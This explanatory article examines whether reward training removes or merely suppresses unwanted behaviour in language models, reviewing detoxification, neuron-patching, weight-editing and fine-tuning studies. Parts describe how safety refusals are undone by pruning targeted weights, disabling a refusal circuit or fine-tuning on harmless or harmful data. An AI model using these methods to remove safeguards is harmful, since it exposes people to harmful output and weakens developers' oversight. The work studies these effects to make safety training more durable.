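$$r = r_{\text{sentiment}} - \lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_2 \sum_{w \in N} \lVert w - w_{\text{original}} \rVert$$

Here $N$ is the set of ten negative value vectors. Anand and Getzen set $\lambda_2$ to $10^{-4}$, tried some other values, and added the term to the sentiment score at the end of each rollout (a sampled text). The plus sign makes the term a bonus for changing these vectors, although in *hacking-gpt* Anand calls it a penalty for preserving negative weights. The bonus grows the further a vector moves, and nothing is deducted if it stays in place.

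The sum depends on negativity only through the initial choice of vectors. Each vector has 768 coordinates, and the probe is a single direction in that space. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the component along the probe by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, and is as likely to increase it as to reduce it. A vector with a component of 1 along the probe would therefore have to move about 28 units in a random direction for the typical change to be large enough to cancel that component, and half of such moves would increase it instead.

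Nearly all of the movement would be in unrelated directions. Whenever the neuron fired, it would add this displacement to the residual stream, raising or lowering the probabilities of arbitrary words. A bonus for distance can therefore damage the model's language long before it removes anything specific.

The bonus is also very small. If each value vector has length 3 and has shifted by 2%, it has moved 0.06 units, and at $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$ the total bonus for all ten is 0.00006. To match the 0.53 that ordinary PPO gained in sentiment, each vector would have to move 530 units. So even an algorithm that could optimize the bonus directly would have gained almost nothing by doing so at this setting.

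A larger $\lambda_2$ creates the opposite problem, because the bonus has no upper limit while the sentiment score can't exceed 1. At $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, moving all ten vectors by one unit adds as much reward as raising a review's sentiment score from the lowest possible value to the highest, and the next unit adds the same amount again. An algorithm that maximised this reward would eventually lower the sentiment score to move the vectors further.

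The gradient of the distance is undefined at the starting point, but this would matter only if the distance were part of the loss. The distance is part of the reward, which the software never differentiates, and the bonus starts at zero.

The design of trlx, a library from the research group CarperAI, suggests that the term did enter as a plain number. CarperAI's standard example of a reward function takes a list of sampled texts and counts how often each contains the word "cats". Such a function has no access to the weights, which fits Anand and Getzen's remark that they had to alter the library's code. According to CarperAI's *Trainers* documentation, trlx first samples texts and stores them with their training data, then computes the loss on the stored batch. A bonus added at the end of a rollout would therefore be fixed before the updates begin. With four passes over each batch, the vectors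 could move repeatedly before the bonus reflected any change.

### What happened in training

Some runs altered the weights, but Anand and Getzen found no stable setting of $\lambda_2$ that removed the negative information from the vectors without destabilising the model's output. The model stopped producing normal language when $\lambda_2$ was too high, and Anand adds in *hacking-gpt* that the negative vectors didn't change when it was too low.

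For these runs, the preprint doesn't report sentiment scores, any measure of fluency, how far the ten vectors moved, or whether they still promoted the same words. "Altered the weights" could therefore mean anything from a shift slightly above PPO's usual 2% to a complete rearrangement.

Anand and Getzen still consider the approach promising and recommend a finer search over $\lambda_2$. But in the reward, $\lambda_2$ scales a push that is zero in expectation, so no value of it can give the push a useful direction. A finer search might well find a value that moves the vectors while preserving the model's language, but there would be no reason to expect the moved vectors to be less negative.

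The term had no effect at low settings and broke the text at high ones, as one would expect if it contributed only noise. This is weak evidence, because a term that did influence the weights as intended would also break the text if it were too strong. The algebra is the stronger objection, but it concerns the expected policy update, and a working PPO program does more than compute that update.

### How a constant could still move the weights

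There are several ways the added term might have moved the weights after all. These are all conjectures, which inspecting the altered code could confirm or rule out.

The sentiment reward, rather than the bonus, may have moved the ten vectors. Ordinary PPO shifts weights by up to about 2%, and Anand and Getzen don't compare these vectors in runs with and without the bonus. The sentiment reward seems the most likely explanation at $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, because the bonus was so small.

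At higher settings, the value function is a better candidate. In many PPO programs it is a small "value head" attached to the language model itself, so the two share most of their weights. EleutherAI's tutorial mentions such a head in trlx, and *I know what is AutoModelForCausalLM*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, describes the version in TRL, a similar library: it converts the model's last hidden state into a single number, the predicted reward. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction,

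$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V - G)^2$$

where $V$ is the prediction and $G$ is the reward that the text went on to receive. If a bonus $B$ increases every $G$, the gradient becomes

$$(V - G - B)\,\nabla_\theta V$$

The bonus contributes $-B\,\nabla_\theta V$, which need not average to zero because predicted rewards can all rise together, unlike the probabilities of texts, which must sum to one.

Suppose the head correctly predicts a reward of 0.50 for a review, and the bonus then adds 0.05. The prediction is now 0.05 too low on every text, so training raises it. This changes the head's weights, and if the error signal also passes into the layers below, their weights change too, including any of the ten vectors whose neurons are active. The effect fades once the predictions account for the bonus.

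This push doesn't depend on the distance of the ten vectors, since a constant 0.05 from any other source would have the same effect. It would also affect all the shared weights, not only the chosen ten vectors. It might even reduce negativity by accident, because the value head has learned to predict high rewards for positive reviews, and its predictions can rise if the model's hidden states become more like those of a positive review. Whether any of this happened depends on whether trlx lets the value error reach those layers.

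Other parts of the program could also cause a flat bonus to affect training. CarperAI's PPO settings include a clipping range for rewards. If the altered code added the bonus before clipping, a large bonus could have raised every text's reward to the upper limit and erased the differences in sentiment. PPO also usually assigns less credit to tokens that come long before the reward. A fixed bonus at the end therefore adds more credit per token in a short text than in a long one, which could favour stopping early, although the 40-token limit leaves little scope for this effect.

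Finally, the distance term may also have been part of the loss. Anand and Getzen describe it as a reward added at the end of the rollout, but elsewhere in the preprint they call it a loss term. If their code differentiated the distance, the gradient pushed the ten vectors directly away from their starting points, which would readily explain why the weights moved and why strong settings broke the language. The experiment would then be a test of a loss regulariser, and a finer search over $\lambda_2$ would be more worthwhile, although the regulariser would still encourage movement in harmful directions as much as in useful ones.

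### Comparisons that are still missing

A simple control would separate most of these explanations. It would repeat a run in which the weights moved, but replace the distance term with the values recorded for it in that run. If the ten vectors move just as far, their distance played no part in moving them. A second control would apply the original bonus to ten randomly chosen value vectors, to test whether selecting them with the probe mattered.

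Anand and Getzen ran neither control, and they didn't compare the bonus with simpler ways of changing the same vectors, such as setting them to zero. They added the bonus to make the negative behaviour harder to reactivate after training, but they don't report whether it did. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

The experiment also ended after the reward training. A short round of fine-tuning the ordinary PPO model and one trained with the bonus on negative reviews would have tested whether the bonus-trained model needed more examples to become negative again.

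## Whether a behaviour can be removed from particular weights

Retraining Anand and Getzen's models on negative reviews would have helped to show whether the bonus had removed the negative behaviour or only suppressed it. A suppressed behaviour stops but its internal basis remains usable, whereas after removal that basis is gone and the model must learn the behaviour again from data. In either case the model may never write a negative review, so the two can look identical from the outside.

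Relearning speed can help distinguish removing a behaviour from suppressing it. Suppose a model that has never seen a bitter review needs 1,000 examples to learn to write them. If the treated model also needs about 1,000, the treatment removed the behaviour. If it needs only 50, most of the internal basis for the behaviour was still there. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, which can be judged only against the comparison model.

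### Where the distinction gets difficult

Several neurons can carry the same content. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the score of "dull" after "The film was". Without them, "dull" would score 0, and the only other candidate, "moving", scores 1. With both neurons active, "dull" has a probability of 95%. If a developer sets one neuron's value vector to zero, the probability falls to 73%, and setting both to zero lowers it to 27%. After the first change, that vector's content is permanently gone, but the model still prefers "dull". So it makes sense to speak of removing a behaviour only from the whole model, not from particular weights. The example also shows why switching off neurons one at a time can mislead. Switching off either neuron alone lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, but switching off both lowers it by 68.

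A model may also be able to infer a fact that has been removed from its weights. Suppose a developer removes a politician's birth year, but the weights still store that she was 30 when she took office in 2010. The model can then work out that she was born in 1979 or 1980. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove her age or the date, although both may be useful elsewhere. The alternative is to train the model to decline the question, which is suppression.

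Other behaviours depend on a general skill. Writing a cruel film review takes grammar, vocabulary and some idea of what makes a film bad, all of which the developer wants to keep. A model with those skills may learn cruelty from a handful of examples even if none of its weights were ever devoted to it, so fast relearning doesn't prove that the behaviour was only suppressed. This can be tested by comparing the treated model with one that has the same general skills but was never trained to be cruel. If the comparison model needs 60 examples and the treated model needs 50, nearly everything specific to cruelty was removed. Even complete removal would offer little protection in that case, because 60 examples are easy to find.

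### The argument for targeting weights

The case for changing chosen weights, rather than only rewarding good behaviour, has four steps:

1. Identifiable weights produce the unwanted behaviour.
2. Reward or preference training stops the behaviour but leaves those weights in place.
3. Further training can put them back to use.
4. Altering those weights therefore makes the change last.

These premises aren't enough to support the conclusion. The chosen weights must be necessary for the behaviour, not just involved in it, because otherwise further training could restore the behaviour using other weights. The change must also destroy what the chosen weights contribute, and rewarding distance from their original values doesn't ensure that.

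Fine-tuning experiments can test whether further training reactivates old weights. The first two premises concern the model after reward training but before any further training, and researchers have tested them by examining the model's internals. Of the two, the premise that reward training leaves the weights in place has better evidence.

### What preference training left in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues followed their search for toxic value vectors with an attempt to train GPT2-medium out of abusive language. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of texts in which one is preferred and the other rejected. DPO needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples during training. For a prompt $x$ with preferred text $y_+$ and rejected text $y_-$, its loss is

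$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more probable than it was under the reference model, or when the rejected text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred text and halving that of the rejected text lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. Adding a term that depends only on the weights would act as a regulariser.

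Lee and colleagues generated the training pairs with GPT2-medium itself. For the preferred texts, the model continued sentences from Wikipedia in the ordinary way. For the rejected ones, the researchers used their toxicity probe to push the model's activations towards abuse during generation. They made 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

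Lee and colleagues found that the weights barely changed. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. That similarity still allows a shift of up to 14%, but they also report an average norm difference below 0.00001 everywhere except in the output embedding. The toxic neurons nevertheless fired less. Since their keys were almost unchanged, their input vectors must have changed.

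A neuron in layer 19, with key vector $k$, strongly promotes swear words. DPO changes the residual stream that a given prompt produces at that layer from $h$ to $h + \delta$, and the neuron's activation falls when $\delta \cdot k$ is negative. Lee and colleagues call $\delta$ an offset and found that it pointed in a fairly consistent direction across prompts.

To trace the offset, they compared it with the changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of the vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These changes still contribute to the offset because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of exactly zero. A change in an inactive neuron's value vector therefore enters the residual stream with its sign reversed.

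The learning rule for value vectors predicts the same reversal. With activation $m$ and gradient $g$ at the layer's output, one step on a single token changes a value vector by $\Delta v = \eta\, m\, g$. The resulting change in the neuron's output is

$$m\,\Delta v = \eta\, m^2 g$$

The square is positive whatever the sign of $m$. An inactive neuron's vector moves against $g$, but its contribution moves along $g$.

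In an invented example, each of 60,000 inactive neurons has an activation of −0.05, and its value vector moves by 0.001 against the offset. Each neuron then adds 0.00005 along the offset, for a total of 3 units. If the toxic neuron's key has a component of −0.7 in that direction, its dot product with the residual stream falls by 2.1, which is enough to silence a neuron that previously fired at 2. These numbers are plausible in scale because GPT2-medium has more than 70,000 value vectors before layer 19.

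To show that the toxic neurons remained usable, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven of them by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training, and perplexity did not get worse. They describe this as enlarging the region of inputs that activates each neuron, but apart from the effect of GPT-2's constant terms, multiplying a key by ten makes positive dot products ten times larger without changing which inputs produce them. More likely, DPO had left these neurons firing weakly on some prompts, and the edit amplified those activations.

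Either way, the result fits suppression. Seven neurons were enough to restore the behaviour without any new training data.

Lee and colleagues conjecture that the changes are so small and widely spread because the KL penalty discourages drastic departures from the original model. (In DPO, the comparison with the reference model has this effect.) They contrast their result with an experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on synthetic tasks without a KL term produced a localised "wrapper" in the late layers.

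### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Larger models show the same pattern of small changes, but the evidence doesn't support the KL penalty as the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward or preference training. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers and types of matrix.

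They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. The similarity between the training texts and the model's own writing mattered more. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in a Llama model that had first been fine-tuned on similar data, but only about 7% in models that had not. Both kinds of run used a reference model, so that alone can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used GPT2-medium itself to write their preferred texts, which fits this account.

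Lee and colleagues' conjecture is about the size and spread of weight changes, so counting changed weights doesn't test it directly. A weaker version may still be true. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Path Not Taken* that, under certain assumptions, a small policy-gradient step stays close to the current model even without an explicit KL term. In that case, policy-gradient training itself keeps the weights near their starting point, without developers having to add a constraint.

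The counts also depend on how large a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Most of these models are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart, so this threshold could miss real changes to weights of that size. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using a threshold relative to each weight's size. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% under supervised fine-tuning.

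Rounding explains much of why weights appear unchanged after a training step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged after the step in bfloat16. This format usually rounds away an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.05, that threshold is about 0.0002. A typical step at the paper's learning rate is 0.000003, so reaching the threshold would take about 65 steps in the same direction. Training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights in which these small steps accumulate, and almost all the weights in that copy change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of a 30-billion-parameter model's 32-bit weights were identical after an update.

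When a developer runs the model in bfloat16, changes that rounding erases don't affect the text. The counts taken after rounding are therefore the relevant ones for behaviour, though they describe the training itself poorly.

The location of the visible changes seems to depend partly on the pretrained weights, whatever the reward is for, and rounding doesn't explain it. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up about 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When the team rotated a layer's weights, which changed the numbers but not the layer's function, the overlap in that layer fell to chance level. A reward against bitter reviews may therefore not reach the weights that produce them.

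The visible changes also tended to miss the most influential weights. Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix by its strongest components and called the largest entries of that approximation principal weights. Earlier tests had shown that altering these weights sharply damages a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed them less often than expected by chance. It also hardly rotated the matrices' strongest directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. Part of the apparent avoidance could be numerical, since larger weights need larger updates to survive rounding. But training runs that could change only principal weights made the slowest progress, while runs restricted mainly to the other weights and to small ones closely matched full training.

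A small part of the change to the weights may account for most of the trained skill. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update to a typical matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it could not be written as a combination of a few directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also finds updates of substantial rank, but reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from the single strongest component.

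Most of these measurements come from models learning mathematics or programming, where the aim is to improve a skill rather than suppress a behaviour. They make it plausible that reward training generally leaves existing weights in place, but they don't track the particular vectors behind an unwanted behaviour.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the toxicity-reduction training on GPT2-medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. After training, the value vectors in all four models had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals.

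### How much the toxic neurons explain

The same experiments give much less support to the claim that a few identifiable weights produce the behaviour. Lee and colleagues' account implied that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee himself, tested this with activation patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their post-DPO averages and let the other neurons respond normally. If reducing the activation of toxic neurons were the whole mechanism, patching them should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

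It fell far short. The first set consisted of the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe. The second, smaller set contained only neurons whose value vectors visibly promoted toxic words.

| Model | Share of DPO's reduction from 256 neurons | Share from neurons that promote toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |
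| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |

The 256 chosen neurons are still unusual, because they make up about 0.26% of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons but account for roughly 90 times that share of the reduction. Even in the most favourable model, however, three-quarters of the effect comes from outside the chosen neurons.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output pointed towards toxicity before and after DPO. Slightly more than half of all neurons pointed less towards it afterwards, and most of the others pointed more towards it. The drop in toxicity was the small net effect of these opposing changes. The neurons that reduced toxicity fell into four groups, according to whether their value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative.

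| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO on the activation | Share of helpful neurons in GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowered | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Made more negative | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raised | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raised towards zero | 50.9% |

A search for toxic neurons that fire strongly finds only the kind in the top row. When Yang and colleagues patched every neuron of that kind in GPT2-medium, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.407 on the scale they used. Patching the neurons in the bottom row as well lowered it to 0.216, close to the 0.210 that DPO achieved. The bottom-row neurons had been adding a little toxicity through negative activations on vectors that pointed away from it.

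Patching all four groups matched or beat DPO in GPT2-medium and Mistral and came close in the other two models. It is unsurprising that patching sometimes did better, because the groups contain only neurons whose change helped and leave out all those that DPO pushed the wrong way. Patching also slightly worsened a measure of how well the models continued Wikipedia sentences.

Yang and colleagues also ran a more demanding check that used no information from the trained models. This time they defined the four groups of neurons without reference to DPO's effect, selected 55% of the neurons in each group, and changed their activations by only 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though again with some loss on the Wikipedia measure.

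These results are about how DPO reduces toxicity and leave open what produced it. The 256 neurons may generate most of the toxic text, with DPO lowering their activations only slightly and counteracting them through thousands of other neurons. Patching in the activations after DPO can't rule this out, because it lowers the toxic neurons' activations only as much as DPO did. Setting their value vectors to zero in the original model would better test whether the behaviour depends on them.

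In a similar-looking test, Lee and colleagues subtracted a vector from the final layer. When they used a single toxic value vector instead of the probe's vector, toxicity fell to 0.305. But subtraction at the final layer counteracts a direction no matter which neurons contributed to it, so the result is weak evidence about the neuron the vector came from.

The two studies suggest that a small set of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Amplifying seven neurons brought GPT2-medium's toxicity back, but its normal level of toxicity depends on a balance across tens of thousands of neurons. The argument for targeting particular weights holds only if the behaviour cannot occur without them. If a developer destroyed those seven neurons, further training might still restore the toxicity by shifting that balance.

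The probe may also oversimplify the target. Yang and colleagues found several separate directions of toxicity in GPT2-medium, and many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Knowing where a model stores something may be a poor guide to where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing. In this method, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. They then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried the information.

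They also changed each fact with ROME, an editing method that alters one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

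A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since edits achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the full explanation. They also tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the task imitated the tracing procedure, but even then the choice of layer predicted the success of an edit much better.

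If an edit at layer 6 can change a model's answer about a fact that tracing finds at layer 18, the edit may override the old answer while leaving its stored form intact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the original fact has been removed.

Research on refusals gives more support to the idea that a behaviour can depend on a few weights. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting just 3% of targeted parameters can undo a model's safety training. Developers want to keep refusals, but the same reasoning applies to behaviours they want to remove.

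In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such weights in three models that had received no safety training but still refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests. They trained an on-off switch for each row of the feed-forward matrices, without changing the weights, to find a small set of rows that would refuse harmful requests on its own while the rest of the network complied. In each model they found such a set, which they call a refusal circuit, containing less than 1% of the rows.

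Switching off the circuit raised the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. Switching off the same number of random rows had a much smaller effect. The circuits also refused every harmful request when they ran alone, but a circuit that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would get the same score.

Repeated searches on the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their rows. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, like the two neurons that both promote "dull". But switching off one circuit almost eliminated refusals, which should not have happened if the model contained another complete and independent circuit. The shared rows may matter most. Switching off only those rows, and then only the others, would help test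 this.

When Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the weights in one circuit, the models complied with fewer harmful requests than after ordinary safety training. Training the circuit also worked better than training a random set of weights of the same size. This result is compatible with the findings on facts, because choosing a layer for one edit is a different problem from choosing thousands of rows to train. It suggests that how useful it is to locate a behaviour depends on the method used to find it and on the change one wants to make.

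The location can also move. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B ordinary safety training and searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one. Circuits from neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 98% at first and by 78% after twenty checkpoints. Some of this drift may come from the search, given how much separate searches differ on a single model. If the rest is real, a list of target weights drawn up before training, like the ten GPT-2 vectors, could be out of date by the time training ends.

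## How well reward-trained changes survive further training

Developers usually train a model more than once. A company that has rewarded a model for kinder film reviews may later fine-tune it on customer-service conversations or reward it for solving math problems. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further. Any of this training might bring back the bitter reviews, even if the new data contains no reviews.

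### Measuring what is left

Let $b_0$ be the rate of a behaviour in the original model, $b_1$ its rate after an intervention and $b_2$ its rate after further training. The retained effect is the share of the original reduction that is left:

$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{b_0 - b_2}{b_0 - b_1}$$

Suppose a model writes bitter reviews for 40% of prompts, reward training cuts this to 5%, and later fine-tuning on recipes raises it to 19%. The retained effect is $(40-19)/(40-5) = 21/35$, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the further training undid none of the reduction, and 0 means the behaviour is back at its original rate. The value is negative if the behaviour becomes more common than it was originally, and above 1 if it becomes rarer than it was just after reward training.

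The ratio is unreliable when the intervention's original effect was small. If the rate fell only from 6% to 4%, a later rise of one percentage point would halve the retained effect, even though a rise that small could easily be sampling noise.

A rise to 19% also doesn't show that an old behaviour has returned, because the model may have learned it afresh from the later data, as it would from a collection of bitter restaurant reviews. To distinguish the two, researchers can give the same further training to a comparison model that was never bitter, like the one for judging relearning speed. If that model also goes from about 5% to 19%, the data alone can account for the rise. If it stays near 5%, the treated model probably still had some of the old basis for bitterness.

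The original model also needs the same further training, for comparison. Suppose the recipes lower its rate from 40% to 19% without any intervention. The formula still gives 0.6, even though the treated and untreated models now behave alike.

Finally, a retained effect is hard to interpret without knowing the amount, kind and learning rate of the further training. The same model could score 0.95 after ten small updates on recipes and 0.1 after a thousand large updates on restaurant reviews.

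### Why a small change can be undone

A model with one adjustable number, a logit $z$, shows how further training can reverse an earlier change. The probability of a behaviour is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reward training moves $z$ from 2 to −2, which cuts the probability from 88% to 12%. Further training then raises $z$ by 0.02 a step.

| Further steps | Logit | Probability | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
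| 0 | −2 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 50 | −1 | 27% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 150 | 1 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 88% | 0 |

In a real model, such a shift can be the sum of tiny changes to many weights, like the distributed offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium. Later training can undo it with equally small changes.

But a short way back matters only if later training goes in that direction. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights,

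$$\Delta z \approx a \cdot \Delta\theta, \qquad a = \nabla_\theta z$$

Suppose the earlier edit moved the weights along $a$. The edit survives if later gradients have no component along $a$, because any number of steps at right angles to $a$ leave the logit at −2. If a tenth of each step's length points back along the edit, undoing the edit takes 2,000 steps, compared with 200 if each step points straight back.

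Steps in random directions would barely affect the edit, because nearly all of their length would go in unrelated directions, as with the distance bonus. In a space of a million dimensions, random drift at the same step length would need about 40 billion steps to shift the logit by 4. So when ordinary fine-tuning undoes an edit quickly, its gradients must point back along the edit fairly consistently. For refusals, one plausible reason is that instruction data consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers.

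The right-angle condition is exact only while $a$ stays constant. In a neural network, training can change how much the edited weights affect the output without changing the weights themselves. For example, a higher activation can compensate for a smaller value vector.

The observed rate of a behaviour is also a poor measure of how strongly the edit suppressed it. A logit of −6 corresponds to a probability of 0.25%, and a logit of −10 to 0.005%. A test with 300 prompts would probably find at most one or two cases at either setting, but if further training raises the logit by 0.02 a step, the deeper suppression takes 200 more steps to undo.

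### Safety training under ordinary fine-tuning

Most of the evidence about lasting changes comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply again. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse through supervised examples and repeated reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-4 then rated the replies to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

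| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

How much of the safety training survived depends on how often the models complied before it. If Llama 2 complied with every request before safety training, it retained $(100-16.1)/(100-0.3)$, or 0.84, of the effect after Alpaca. If it complied with only 30%, it retained 0.47.

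Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama 2's safety. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%. The kind of data mattered most, since 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8%. Such examples teach compliance directly, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the old behaviour was still latent.

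In Qi and colleagues' tests, more passes through the data did not reliably make the models more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) contrasts this with experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which harmfulness tended to grow with the number of passes. It also notes that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, and that different judging models can disagree about the same reply.

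In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first gave some copies extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca examples for five epochs and measured how many harmful requests received an unsafe reply.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
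|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Compared with the control models, which received no extra examples, the extra training appears to have had almost no benefit. In one case it gave Llama a 16-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points after 5,000 examples. In the other cases it made no difference or left the model worse off. Each figure averages only two runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

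However, the training in these runs was harsh. With 100 examples in batches of 20, five passes make only 25 updates, but these reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. After training on 5,000 examples, the score was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues stress that refusals suffered far more than general ability, which is true after 100 examples, but after 5,000 the training had also badly damaged general ability.

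The models' safe behavior survived much better when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Without extra safety training, 2.4% of Llama's replies were unsafe after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed above 65%. Qwen reached only 9.1% after 5,000. The choice of fine-tuning method thus affected safety more than training on thousands of extra refusals did.

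Another experiment by Guo and colleagues bears on the right-angle condition. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful data, then fine-tuned on the 100 that matched least. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples then gave unsafe replies 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. This suggests that direction matters, as the one-parameter model predicts, but even the least similar examples did a lot of damage. A gradient measured at the start may also be a poor guide after several large updates. A different ranking method gave weaker results, and one of the three Llama models did worse with it than with random examples.

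### Whether the refusals were gone

Refusals were almost as easy to restore as to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe replies back to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Making the reply begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also cut unsafe replies without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000.

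Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning suppresses refusals without removing their internal basis. The logit lens results are consistent with this, because refusal words still gained support in the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, though compliance words gained more. But an apology makes a refusal more likely in almost any model trained on enough polite English. The study lacks a comparison with a model that never had safety training and was given the same apology or the same 10 examples.

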